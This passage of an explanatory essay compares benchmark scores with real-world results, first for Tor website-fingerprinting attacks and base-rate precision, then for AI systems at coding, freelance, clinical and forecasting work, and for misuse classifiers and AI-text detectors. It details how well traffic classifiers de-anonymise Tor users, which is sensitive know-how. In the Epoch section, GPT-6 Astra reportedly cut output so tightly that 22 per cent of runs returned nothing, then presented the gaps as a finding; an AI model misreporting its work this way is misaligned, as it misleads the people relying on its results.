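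These results are for popular sites. Cherubin and colleagues got poor scores on a wider range, which suggests that less visited sites would be harder to recognise, although some might still be easy.

### Scripted visits among real users

Shadbeh and colleagues got a very different result when they used real users' traffic only for the background. They ran an entry relay in Canada and recorded its users' traffic as unmonitored visits, without storing any addresses. For the monitored visits, they used their own computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom to load 103 chosen pages at least 200 times each through the same relay. They knew which page each computer was loading, so they could label these visits by page.

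The researchers couldn't check whether a real user had also opened one of the 103 pages, and a classifier that correctly recognised such a visit would be marked wrong. To make this unlikely, they chose pages from sites outside the 10,000 most popular. They estimate the chance at no more than 1 in 10,000 per visit.

They trained Deep Fingerprinting on the visits from Australia and tested it on the visits from Canada, a change of network that caused some other classifiers to fail. It reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922. On the scripted dataset that Sirinam and Juarez had collected, its precision was 0.951 and its recall was 0.940. Replacing the scripted background with a real one therefore barely changed its scores.

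The precision figures are based on ten unmonitored visits for every monitored one, a base rate of 9 per cent. The researchers chose this ratio to compare classifiers, and precision would be lower if monitored visits were rarer. The traffic dates from before Tor introduced Conflux, which can split a page load between two circuits. When the researchers repeated the test on Conflux traffic, with their relay carrying only one of the two circuits, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.38.

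The classifier did well on most pages, not just a few easy ones. With the threshold set so that 0.5 per cent of unmonitored visits caused a false alarm, for 78 per cent of the pages it made errors on fewer than a tenth of visits. The relay's ability to separate circuits contributed little to the high score. When the researchers repeated the test with all of a user's simultaneous traffic mixed together, as an internet provider would see it, F1 fell only from 0.94 to 0.92.

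A more serious concern is that scripts made all the monitored visits and people made nearly all the others. Any difference between the two could help the classifier reject the background, even if it had nothing to do with the page. Shadbeh and colleagues took steps to reduce this risk. For example, they cut off the ends of traces because their script closed the browser shortly after each page loaded, which could leave a recognisable pattern. They also discarded background circuits of fewer than 200 cells. The smallest monitored page produced about 300, so a classifier could have rejected these short circuits by length alone. After all the cleaning, about 1 per cent of the recorded background circuits remained.

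These precautions make an obvious artefact less likely, but the scripted visits still differed from human browsing. Every monitored visit was a single page load with no clicks, interruptions or second page from the same site. The researchers say the next step is to test on real, accurately labelled monitored visits.

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest that earlier tests gave low scores mainly because of domain labels or a shortage of training examples. A shortage can't explain Jansen's closed-world result, since Deep Fingerprinting had 800 genuine training traces for each site and still scored at most 70 per cent. The labels are a more plausible cause, but Jansen's monitored visits came from real users and had domain labels, while those of Shadbeh and colleagues came from scripts and had page labels, so comparing the two scores can't show how much each difference contributes.

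### The test that nobody has run

| Test | Monitored visits | Background | Recorded at | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirinam and Juarez, laboratory | Scripts | None | User's computer | Home page | 98.3% accuracy on 95 sites |
| Cherubin and colleagues, main test | Real users | Real users | Exit | Domain | Accuracy above 95% for 5 sites, below 80% for 25, below 60% for 100 |
| Cherubin and colleagues, monitored or not | Real users | Real users | Exit | Domain | Average precision 0.03 after scripted training, 0.52 after genuine training, on the best of ten sets |
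| Cherubin and colleagues, change of relay | Scripts | None | Exit for training, entry for testing | Domain | 86.4% accuracy on 5 sites, 65.1% on 50 |
| Jansen and colleagues, replayed traces | Real users | Real users | Exit, converted to entry | Domain | Median F1 of 0.35 |
| Jansen, closed world | Real users | None | Exit, converted to entry | Domain | 46% or 70% accuracy on 100 sites, depending on training |
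| Jansen, open world | Real users | Real users | Exit, converted to entry | Domain | Median recall 0.66, median precision 0.21 |
| Shadbeh and colleagues | Scripts | Real users | Entry | Page | Precision 0.956, recall 0.922 |

Shadbeh and colleagues also compare designs, but they describe Cherubin's test as using scripted monitored visits and real background traffic, recorded at an entry relay. None of the three experiments in the table matches that description. In the two that used real traffic, real users also made the monitored visits, and the recording took place at the exit. The experiment at the entry relay had no background traffic.

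No row in the table combines real monitored visits, a recording made at the entry and labels that identify the page. Tor's design makes that combination very hard to obtain. The entry relay can't read the destination, and the exit relay can normally read only the domain, because the website connection's own encryption hides the rest of the address.

A researcher who ran both the entry and exit relays of a circuit could try to match their traffic and attach the exit's label to the entry's trace. But this would reveal which user had visited which site, which Tor exists to prevent. Cherubin and colleagues ruled out classifying real users' traffic at their entry relay for that reason. They modified the relay to export only circuits that their own script had marked with a special cell.

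Volunteers could agree to have their browsing recorded and labelled on their own computers. Members of the Tor Research Safety Board, which advises researchers on how to study the network without endangering its users, suggested something similar to Cherubin and colleagues. The researchers decided against it because volunteers would not represent the variety of Tor users and their software. Jansen and colleagues rejected the idea for GTT23 on similar grounds, and added that it would expose the volunteers to significant extra risk.

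## How AI systems did at work compared with their benchmark scores

AI evaluators have more freedom than Tor researchers, because programmers, freelancers and doctors can agree to take part in a study. Several groups have therefore compared benchmark scores with results in real work, and found three kinds of gap.

A system may succeed less often at the same task once conditions change, as Deep Fingerprinting did on genuine Tor traffic. In that case, the score was a poor guide to how often the system succeeds. Two other gaps can appear even when the score is accurate, because it measured something else. The people who receive the work may apply a stricter standard than the benchmark's grading rule, or the system may do its part as well as its score suggests while the person using it is no faster and no better off.

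### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

A patch, or proposed code change, counts as correct on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the automatic tests, but the projects that supplied the tasks merge a patch into their software only after a maintainer accepts it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 AI-written patches much as they would review new ones. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks. They came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

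The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68 per cent of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50. On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

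The adjustment is sensible but rough, because it assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones. The human patches also had an advantage. As OpenAI points out, such code often comes out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, whereas the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

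Whether the benchmark score was wrong depends on why maintainers rejected the patches. Some patches did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. The tests missed these failures, so the score was too high even as a measure of working code. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and maintainers rejected them under a stricter standard than the tests applied. METR found both kinds of rejection, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches did not solve the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

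METR also counted as successes the patches that maintainers judged to be more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable. The models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests, so maintainers' fussiness about final details can't explain the whole gap.

An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, is weaker evidence. METR's own staff did the reviewing, and they looked at one model on 18 tasks. Those tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample.

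The 2026 review is already dated too, because several generations of models have followed Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Its trend line is little help in estimating the current gap. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error.

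### Developers working with and without AI

A programmer can save time with a rejected patch that needs only a little repair, or lose time on a correct one that takes too long to check. METR's best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured time directly. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

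The researchers defined the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Before starting, the developers predicted −24 per cent. Afterwards they believed that it had been −20 per cent. The measured value was +19 per cent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39, so the tools had slowed them down. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent. The simple difference in average times was even larger, at 34 per cent, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take.

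The best models of the period could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. A tool with that success rate can still slow its user down. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, prompting the tool and checking its output takes c minutes, and the output is usable with probability p. If a failed attempt leaves nothing of value, the expected time with the tool is c + (1 − p)T, so the tool saves time only if c is less than pT. On a two-hour task, prompting and checking must take less than an hour if p is 50 per cent, and less than half an hour if a project's strict reviewers cut p to 25 per cent. A stricter standard of success can therefore be one reason the tool saves no time.

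The observations of Becker and colleagues fit this account fairly well. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the tools' suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code. In preliminary work on some of the same projects, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. The developers were also unusually hard to help, because they already knew the code well and relied on unwritten knowledge. The researchers found some evidence for 5 of the 21 explanations they examined, including the developers' excessive optimism. Optimism probably mattered a good deal, since the developers could ignore the AI whenever they expected it to be slower.

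SWE-bench Verified measures how often a model can solve a short, isolated task alone, while the trial measured how much time an expert saves by using AI on a familiar project. The trial therefore doesn't show that the benchmark score was wrong. The mistake was to infer the time saved from the score, and the experts who did so got even the direction of the effect wrong.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first trial, the estimated change in task time was −18 per cent, with an interval from −38 to +9. For the 47 new developers, it was −4 per cent, with an interval from −15 to +9. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include a slowdown.

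METR regards these figures as unreliable because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to join at all, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Discarding awkward cases raises the score in website fingerprinting, but here the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most, so the estimates of how much AI helped are probably too low.

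The size of the underestimate is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20 per cent, using assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that deliberately favour AI. It was also difficult to measure time at all in the follow-up, because developers who set an agent to work often did something else while they waited.

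Other evidence from 2026 points to larger gains but is less rigorous. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI increased their speed by a median of three times and the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged themselves. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This measure doesn't rely on self-reports, but AI models estimated the hours.

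At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code was worth as much as before, though others at METR disagree. This increase is much smaller than the rise in code because writing code is only part of research, so even an accurate count of code can exaggerate how much the agents help a researcher.

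### Freelance projects and office tasks

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark mostly from jobs that professionals had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past work, added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 projects in all. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished work. The jobs include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median job took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

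An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard, particularly in design.

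The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models were already close to human experts on another benchmark, of tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web searches. Both results can be true because earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, while freelance work includes a lot of video, audio and three-dimensional design. In October 2025, near-parity on the office tasks was therefore a poor guide to how models would do on remote work as a whole.

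The 2.5 per cent is no longer a guide to what AI can do. The figures for mid-2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*:

| When | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
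| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also gave the later models better tools and a second agent to criticise their work. Even so, the drop in the failure rate from 39 projects in 40 to three in five is large.

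The index is still a benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with people, and made sure that every brief contained enough information to finish the job. Like the fingerprinting datasets in which a script loaded addresses that real people had requested, the index uses real cases under controlled conditions. A real client might change the brief halfway through, which would make the job harder, or ask for a revision, which would give the AI a second chance.

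The Center for AI Safety also provides one of the few clear examples of a wrong score. To save money, it built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and adjusted the judge's threshold until its acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched their 3.3 per cent. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.3 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.3 per cent. The judge and the people graded the same projects to what was meant to be the same standard, so the whole difference was grading error. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the model to discover that the picture didn't show it. The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

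Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

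Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. However, the results would have looked better if Hong and colleagues had not removed a basic chart-making task. They removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

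In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models still did not meet the employee standard, although they topped Epoch's index of benchmark results. Eleven tasks at one research institute can't represent office work in general, but they do show how much a score for partial success can differ from a score for finished work.

Arithmetic explains some of that gap. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a system meets each one 65 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in only about 1 job in 75. At 95 per cent per requirement, it will complete about 60 per cent of jobs. Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation suggests why a strict measure like the automation rate can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Buyers may miss the progress in between if they look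 only at finished work, or expect finished work too soon if they look only at partial scores.

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used GPT-4o in a tool called AI Consult. The tool checks the clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must read before continuing, but the clinician still makes the final decision. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's effect on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic.

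Independent doctors rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The researchers calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that roughly 29 per cent of visits with AI had diagnostic errors, compared with 35 per cent without it, and that roughly 48 per cent had treatment errors, compared with 55 per cent without it.

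Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version of the tool. When Penda's quality team checked the tool's responses in 100 cases, it gave 85 of them one of the top two grades on a five-point scale and found none that were harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits, and in many of the cases the team checked, they had not acted on correct advice. So the grades, though a fair measure of the advice, did not measure the tool's effect on care.

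The new version ran automatically, but that alone did not solve the problem. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left only slightly fewer unresolved than colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach the others and sent each clinician a comparison with their peers. The gap between the two groups then widened. A test of the same model in the first month alone would have underestimated what it could do in the clinics.

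The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few patients in either group reported a problem that the calls could have revealed only a fairly large effect. The doctors also rated the visits from written notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. Some of the improvement, especially the 32 per cent fall in history-taking errors, may therefore have been better record-keeping. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits.

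Korom and colleagues note that language models often outperform doctors on benchmarks, and they blame poor implementation for the lack of measurable benefits in live care. Their results support that explanation for clinicians' work, since errors fell once Penda built the tool into the visit and persuaded people to use it. Members of the public who used chatbots for medical advice in a separate trial faced a different difficulty, because they had no medical training.

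### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests test almost the same task that forecasters do in practice. Entrants estimate the probability of real events that haven't happened yet, and are scored once the outcomes are known. An AI system therefore can't have memorised the answers, and the grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of good work. In Cherubin and colleagues' exit-relay test, the prediction also came before the answer.

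AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Winning one contest takes some luck, particularly with many entrants, so team results are better evidence of how AI and human forecasters compare in general. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August. The gap had been similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points, so older findings that professionals are clearly better no longer hold.

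A company that wants probabilities for questions like these can expect a bot to do about as well as it did in the contest, because the task and the standard of success are the same. The company may still gain little if the forecasts don't change its decisions. Contest questions also come with precise wording and a date by which the answer will be known, whereas a company often has to work out which question to ask.

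## Rare targets and false alarms

A classifier can have the same recall and false-positive rate in use as in the laboratory and still be wrong most of the times it reports a monitored visit, because precision falls as monitored visits become rarer. With a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, about 91 per cent of its reports are correct when there are nine unmonitored visits for every monitored one, but only about 8 per cent are correct when there are a thousand.

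The traffic and the classifier are the same in both cases, so researchers can calculate this part of the gap without a new experiment. The difficult part is estimating how rare the targets are.

### Precision at a stated ratio

*High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, 2020) introduced r-precision, where r is the number of unmonitored visits for each monitored one in actual use. Earlier papers had often calculated precision directly from their test counts, which depend on how many pages of each kind the researchers chose to load. Many loaded similar numbers of both, in effect assuming that about half of people's visits are to monitored pages.

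Wang starts from rates instead. Suppose that users make P monitored visits and N unmonitored ones. The classifier then produces:

- correct reports, numbering recall × P
- wrong positives, numbering the wrong-positive rate × P, which are visits to one monitored page that the classifier attributes to another
- false positives, numbering the false-positive rate × N

Dividing the correct reports by the total, cancelling P and writing r for N/P gives

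```
r-precision = recall / (recall + wrong-positive rate + r × false-positive rate)
```

Wrong positives need their own rate because only the false-positive rate is multiplied by r, the number of unmonitored visits per monitored visit. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 monitored and 1,000 unmonitored visits. It identifies 900 monitored visits correctly, assigns 20 to the wrong monitored site, and raises 2 false alarms on unmonitored visits. At r = 100, its precision is 0.80. Counting the 20 misidentified visits as false alarms would give 0.29.

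Shadbeh and colleagues provide a real example. They trained Deep Fingerprinting with 2,000 and then with 20,000 unmonitored traces, and set the threshold each time so that recall was 0.90. The larger training set cut the false-positive rate from about 0.008 to about 0.002. Both rates look tiny, but they lead to very different precision as r grows. The figures for r = 100 below are the researchers' own, and the others follow from the formula if wrong positives are ignored:

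| Unmonitored visits per monitored visit (r) | Precision at a false-positive rate of 0.008 | Precision at a false-positive rate of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

### How rare the targets are

A ratio of 2,000 is not extreme. In GTT23, the dataset of genuine exit traces, Jansen and colleagues found that the median domain accounted for 5 in 10,000 visits, or 1 in 2,000. That median leaves out the rarest sites because it covers only domains with at least 30 circuits of 1,000 cells or more.

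However, r describes the whole monitored set, while 5 in 10,000 is the frequency of one domain. The precision of 0.18 therefore applies to an attacker whose entire list accounts for one visit in 2,000. If each of the 103 pages that Shadbeh and colleagues monitored were as popular as the median domain, r would be about 18 and precision about 0.96. A long list of fairly popular sites is easier to monitor precisely than a short list of obscure ones if the false-positive rate stays the same.

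The 103 pages came from sites outside the 10,000 most popular. The researchers estimated that at most one background visit in 10,000 would go to any of these pages, which implies an r of about 10,000 or more. That limit may be too low. The ranking guarantees it only for a single site, because 10,000 other sites are at least as popular. For 103 sites together, the guaranteed limit is about 1 in 100. The researchers give good reasons to expect far fewer visits than that, because popularity falls steeply down the ranking and the ranking counts visits to a whole site, not to one page. A realistic r for their pages is therefore at least about 100 and quite possibly in the thousands.

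Yet they report mainly at r = 10. They explain that the best classifiers all score close to 1 at r = 1, while false alarms dominate the results at very high ratios, so r = 10 better separates the good classifiers from one another. That makes r = 10 a sensible benchmark for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that the attack is highly effective against real Tor traffic, because an attacker monitoring these pages would face the high ratios at which performance collapses. Their published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 0.0034 at the threshold that gives the headline precision of 0.956. At r = 1,000, the same threshold would give a precision of about 0.21.

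An attacker could choose a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of about 0.0005, Deep Fingerprinting still classified more than three-quarters of visits correctly for more than 71 per cent of the pages. The lower rate would help a great deal at r = 1,000, but at r = 10,000 even perfect recall would give a precision of only 0.17.

The ratio also varies from person to person. Wang asked acquaintances to run a program that counted visits in their ordinary browser histories, and published the results for four of them. For the 100 most popular pages, r was between 14 and 33 when he counted each site once per session. For 100 pages that some countries ban, mostly file-sharing and streaming sites, it was 274, 1,896, 2,534 and 54,338, the last based on a single visit. Four people who were not using Tor are not enough to set a standard value, but the differences between them show why one precision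 figure can't describe everyone's risk. An attacker who already suspects someone of reading a particular site faces a much lower r than one who searches the traffic of strangers.

### The base-rate objection and an answer to it

Mike Perry, a Tor developer, had raised the problem in the Tor Project's 2013 critique of fingerprinting research. He considered an attacker compiling a list of suspects. If the attacker's classifier has a false-positive rate f, the chance that it wrongly flags someone at least once in n independent page loads is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, which he described as typical of the literature, the attacker would wrongly flag 18 per cent of users after 100 loads each and 86.5 per cent after 1,000.

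The second figure is probably too high, for a reason Perry gives. He argues that false alarms depend on the page, so if a page resembles the target, the classifier will mistake it for the target every time. Because people return to the same pages, 1,000 loads are not 1,000 independent chances of an error. Some users would set off false alarms constantly and others never would. This is hardly better for the attacker, who can't rule out the users who set off false alarms by watching them for longer.

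Perry also held that false-positive rates must be far below one in a million, which is stricter than necessary for most attacks. At a rate of one in a million and a recall of 0.9, precision stays above 0.9 until r reaches 100,000.

Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, tested the objection with data. Their classifier monitored the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter against a background of up to about 35,000 others. It had an accuracy above 90 per cent, a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2.6 per cent. If users chose among 30,000 pages at random, only 0.4 per cent of its reports of a visit to a monitored page would be correct.

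Juarez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody browses at random, so they took base rates from the browsing logs of 80 people whom other researchers had paid to work on supplied computers. The four home pages made up 3.5 per cent of visits, which raised precision to 53 per cent. For four less popular pages, with 0.5 per cent of visits, the paper reports a precision of 0.13 per cent, but its formula gives about 13 per cent. The classifier's error rates were the same throughout, so the range from 0.4 to 53 per cent comes entirely from assumptions about what people visit.

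A classifier normally has to choose the best match even when every match is poor, so they also tried rejecting its answer when its confidence was too low. False alarms fell from 647 to 235 without a loss of recall. They concluded that this was only a partial solution, because some unmonitored pages resembled monitored ones so closely that the classifier misidentified them with high confidence.

Wang took the idea further. His test used 200 loads of each of the 100 most popular pages and one load of each of the next 80,000. At r = 1,000, the best existing classifier, Deep Fingerprinting, had a precision of 0.14. He then tried three ways of rejecting doubtful reports from six older classifiers:

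- Confidence: reject the report if other monitored pages match the trace nearly as well.
- Distance: reject it if the trace is unusually far from known traces of the page, or closer to those of another page.
- Agreement: reject it unless several different classifiers name the same page.

The confidence method worked best. It raised the precision of k-fingerprinting, a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, from 0.024 to at least 0.86 at r = 1,000, but lowered recall from about 0.9 to about 0.4. Requiring four classifiers to agree did nearly as well, with a precision of at least 0.845.

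For many attackers, fewer false alarms are worth losing half the recall, since people who visit a site once tend to return. Wang simulated an attacker who watches 1,000 page loads and wants to know whether the person visits monitored pages at all. The improved classifier identified the person 63 per cent of the time when two of the loads were of monitored pages, and 99 per cent of the time when ten were. It flagged no innocent users, while the original classifier flagged between 25 and 43 per cent of them, depending on how rare the target visits were. For this attacker, the change largely removes the problem Perry raised of ever-growing lists of suspects.

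The improved classifier raised no false alarms on the 80,000 unmonitored pages, but by the statistical method Wang used, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 20,000. He therefore writes "at least 0.86." A test of that size can support a claim about r = 1,000 but provides very little evidence about r = 100,000.

The method also failed when the background resembled the targets. When the targets were 100 sensitive Wikipedia articles and the background was other Wikipedia articles, the improved classifier had a precision of only 0.008 at r = 1,000. All of these traces were scripted. Jansen's open-world test used genuine traces, and median precision was 0.49 with a stricter threshold that kept recall at or above 0.2, the same minimum Wang allowed.

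### Averages over visits and over sites

Base rates matter within the monitored set too. A test with equal numbers of traces per site gives every site the same weight, so its average can hide failure on a busy site, while an average over visits can hide failure on many quiet ones. In an invented example, one site gets 15,000 visits and the classifier identifies all of them, while 306 other sites share 10,000 visits and it identifies a tenth of the visits to each. Its accuracy is 64 per cent averaged over visits and about 10 per cent averaged over sites.

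Cherubin and colleagues found almost this situation when they tested sites of varying popularity. A few busy sites, one of them probably Tor Browser's update check, raised accuracy to around 60 per cent. The researchers grouped the 307 sites by the share of visits the attack missed: up to a quarter for 12 sites, a quarter to a half for 18, a half to three quarters for 15, and more than three quarters for 262. Recall averaged over sites was therefore between 7 and 32 per cent.

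The right average depends on the purpose. The average over visits suits an attacker who wants to identify as much traffic as possible. Someone who runs a small site and wants to know whether its readers are safe learns nothing from a figure dominated by update checks, and needs the result for that site or at least for similar sites.

The mix of unmonitored visits also matters, and r-precision doesn't correct for it. Wang argues that the size of the web is no obstacle to an attack. He thinks precision fell in earlier studies as they added unmonitored pages only because r also rose. When he held r at 20 and increased the number of unmonitored pages from 100 to 80,000, the precision of one improved classifier rose from 0.28 to 0.93.

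That convincingly accounts for the number of pages, but not for how often people visit them. Wang loaded each unmonitored page once, so a page that the classifier mistakes for a target adds 1 in 80,000 to the measured false-positive rate. If that page receives 2 per cent of real unmonitored visits, it adds 2 percentage points to the rate in real use. Jansen and colleagues note more generally that the false-positive rate depends on the base rates of the unmonitored sites. The remedy is to measure the rate on real background traffic, as Shadbeh and colleagues did.

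### Misuse classifiers and detectors of AI-written text

The formula applies unchanged to AI systems that are detectors, such as the classifiers AI companies use to flag conversations in which someone seeks help with something harmful, such as a weapon or a cyberattack. Harmful conversations correspond to monitored visits, and harmless conversations correspond to unmonitored visits. A wrong positive would be a harmful conversation about explosives that the classifier labels as hacking.

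Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, a precision of just under 1 per cent.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only declines to answer, ordinary users are wrongly refused once in 1,000 conversations, and precision hardly matters. If the company closes accounts or informs the police, a precision of 1 per cent would be disastrous. Perry's calculation also applies here. If errors were independent, 63 per cent of harmless users would have had at least one false flag after 1,000 conversations.

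Wang's remedy of requiring classifiers to agree also applies here. If a second, more careful classifier checks only the flagged conversations, and confirms 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the others, about 86 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises to 46 per cent. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. A toxicologist's questions about poisons may well fool both, just as Wikipedia articles look alike to every traffic classifier.

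The background is easier to obtain than it was for Tor. A company can run its classifier on a sample of real conversations and treat every flag as a false alarm, much as Shadbeh and colleagues treated all their unlabelled traffic as unmonitored. At the rates above, this overstates the false-positive rate by only about 1 per cent. Once the classifier is precise enough that many of its flags are correct, this no longer works, and people have to read the flagged conversations. The sample must also be large. To show that precision is at least 50 per cent at r = 100,000, by the method Wang used, the company would have to run the classifier on about 400,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

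Detectors of AI-written text face a different base rate, because AI writing is often common. A detector might, again for illustration, have a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If one student essay in 100 is AI-written, 48 per cent of the essays it flags will be AI-written. If one essay in five is AI-written, that figure rises to 96 per cent. The detector's precision would therefore improve as more students used AI, even if the detector itself stayed the same.

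Innocent students would gain almost nothing from the improvement, because the detector wrongly accuses about ten of them per 1,000 essays in the first case and eight in the second. A school needs the precision to know how far to trust a report, but a student who writes without AI cares about the false-positive rate among people who write in a similar way. An overall rate of 1 per cent could combine a rate of 8 per cent for the tenth of students with a formulaic style and 0.2 per cent for the rest. Averaging over essays would hide this difference, as averaging over visits hid the 262 sites in Cherubin's test.

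A student may write an essay and then have an AI system polish it. Until the school decides whether such essays count as AI-written, neither the base rate nor the false-positive rate has a definite value. Traffic researchers don't have this problem, because a visit either went to a monitored page or didn't.

### Benchmarks without a background class

Most AI benchmarks don't test detection. The system should attempt every exam question or programming task in the set, and there is no large class of other cases that it should ignore. Without such a class there are no false positives and no r, so r-precision can't turn a score on SWE-bench Verified into an estimate of success at work. r-precision is relevant only when the job includes finding the cases, such as searching a large program for security flaws when most of the code has none.

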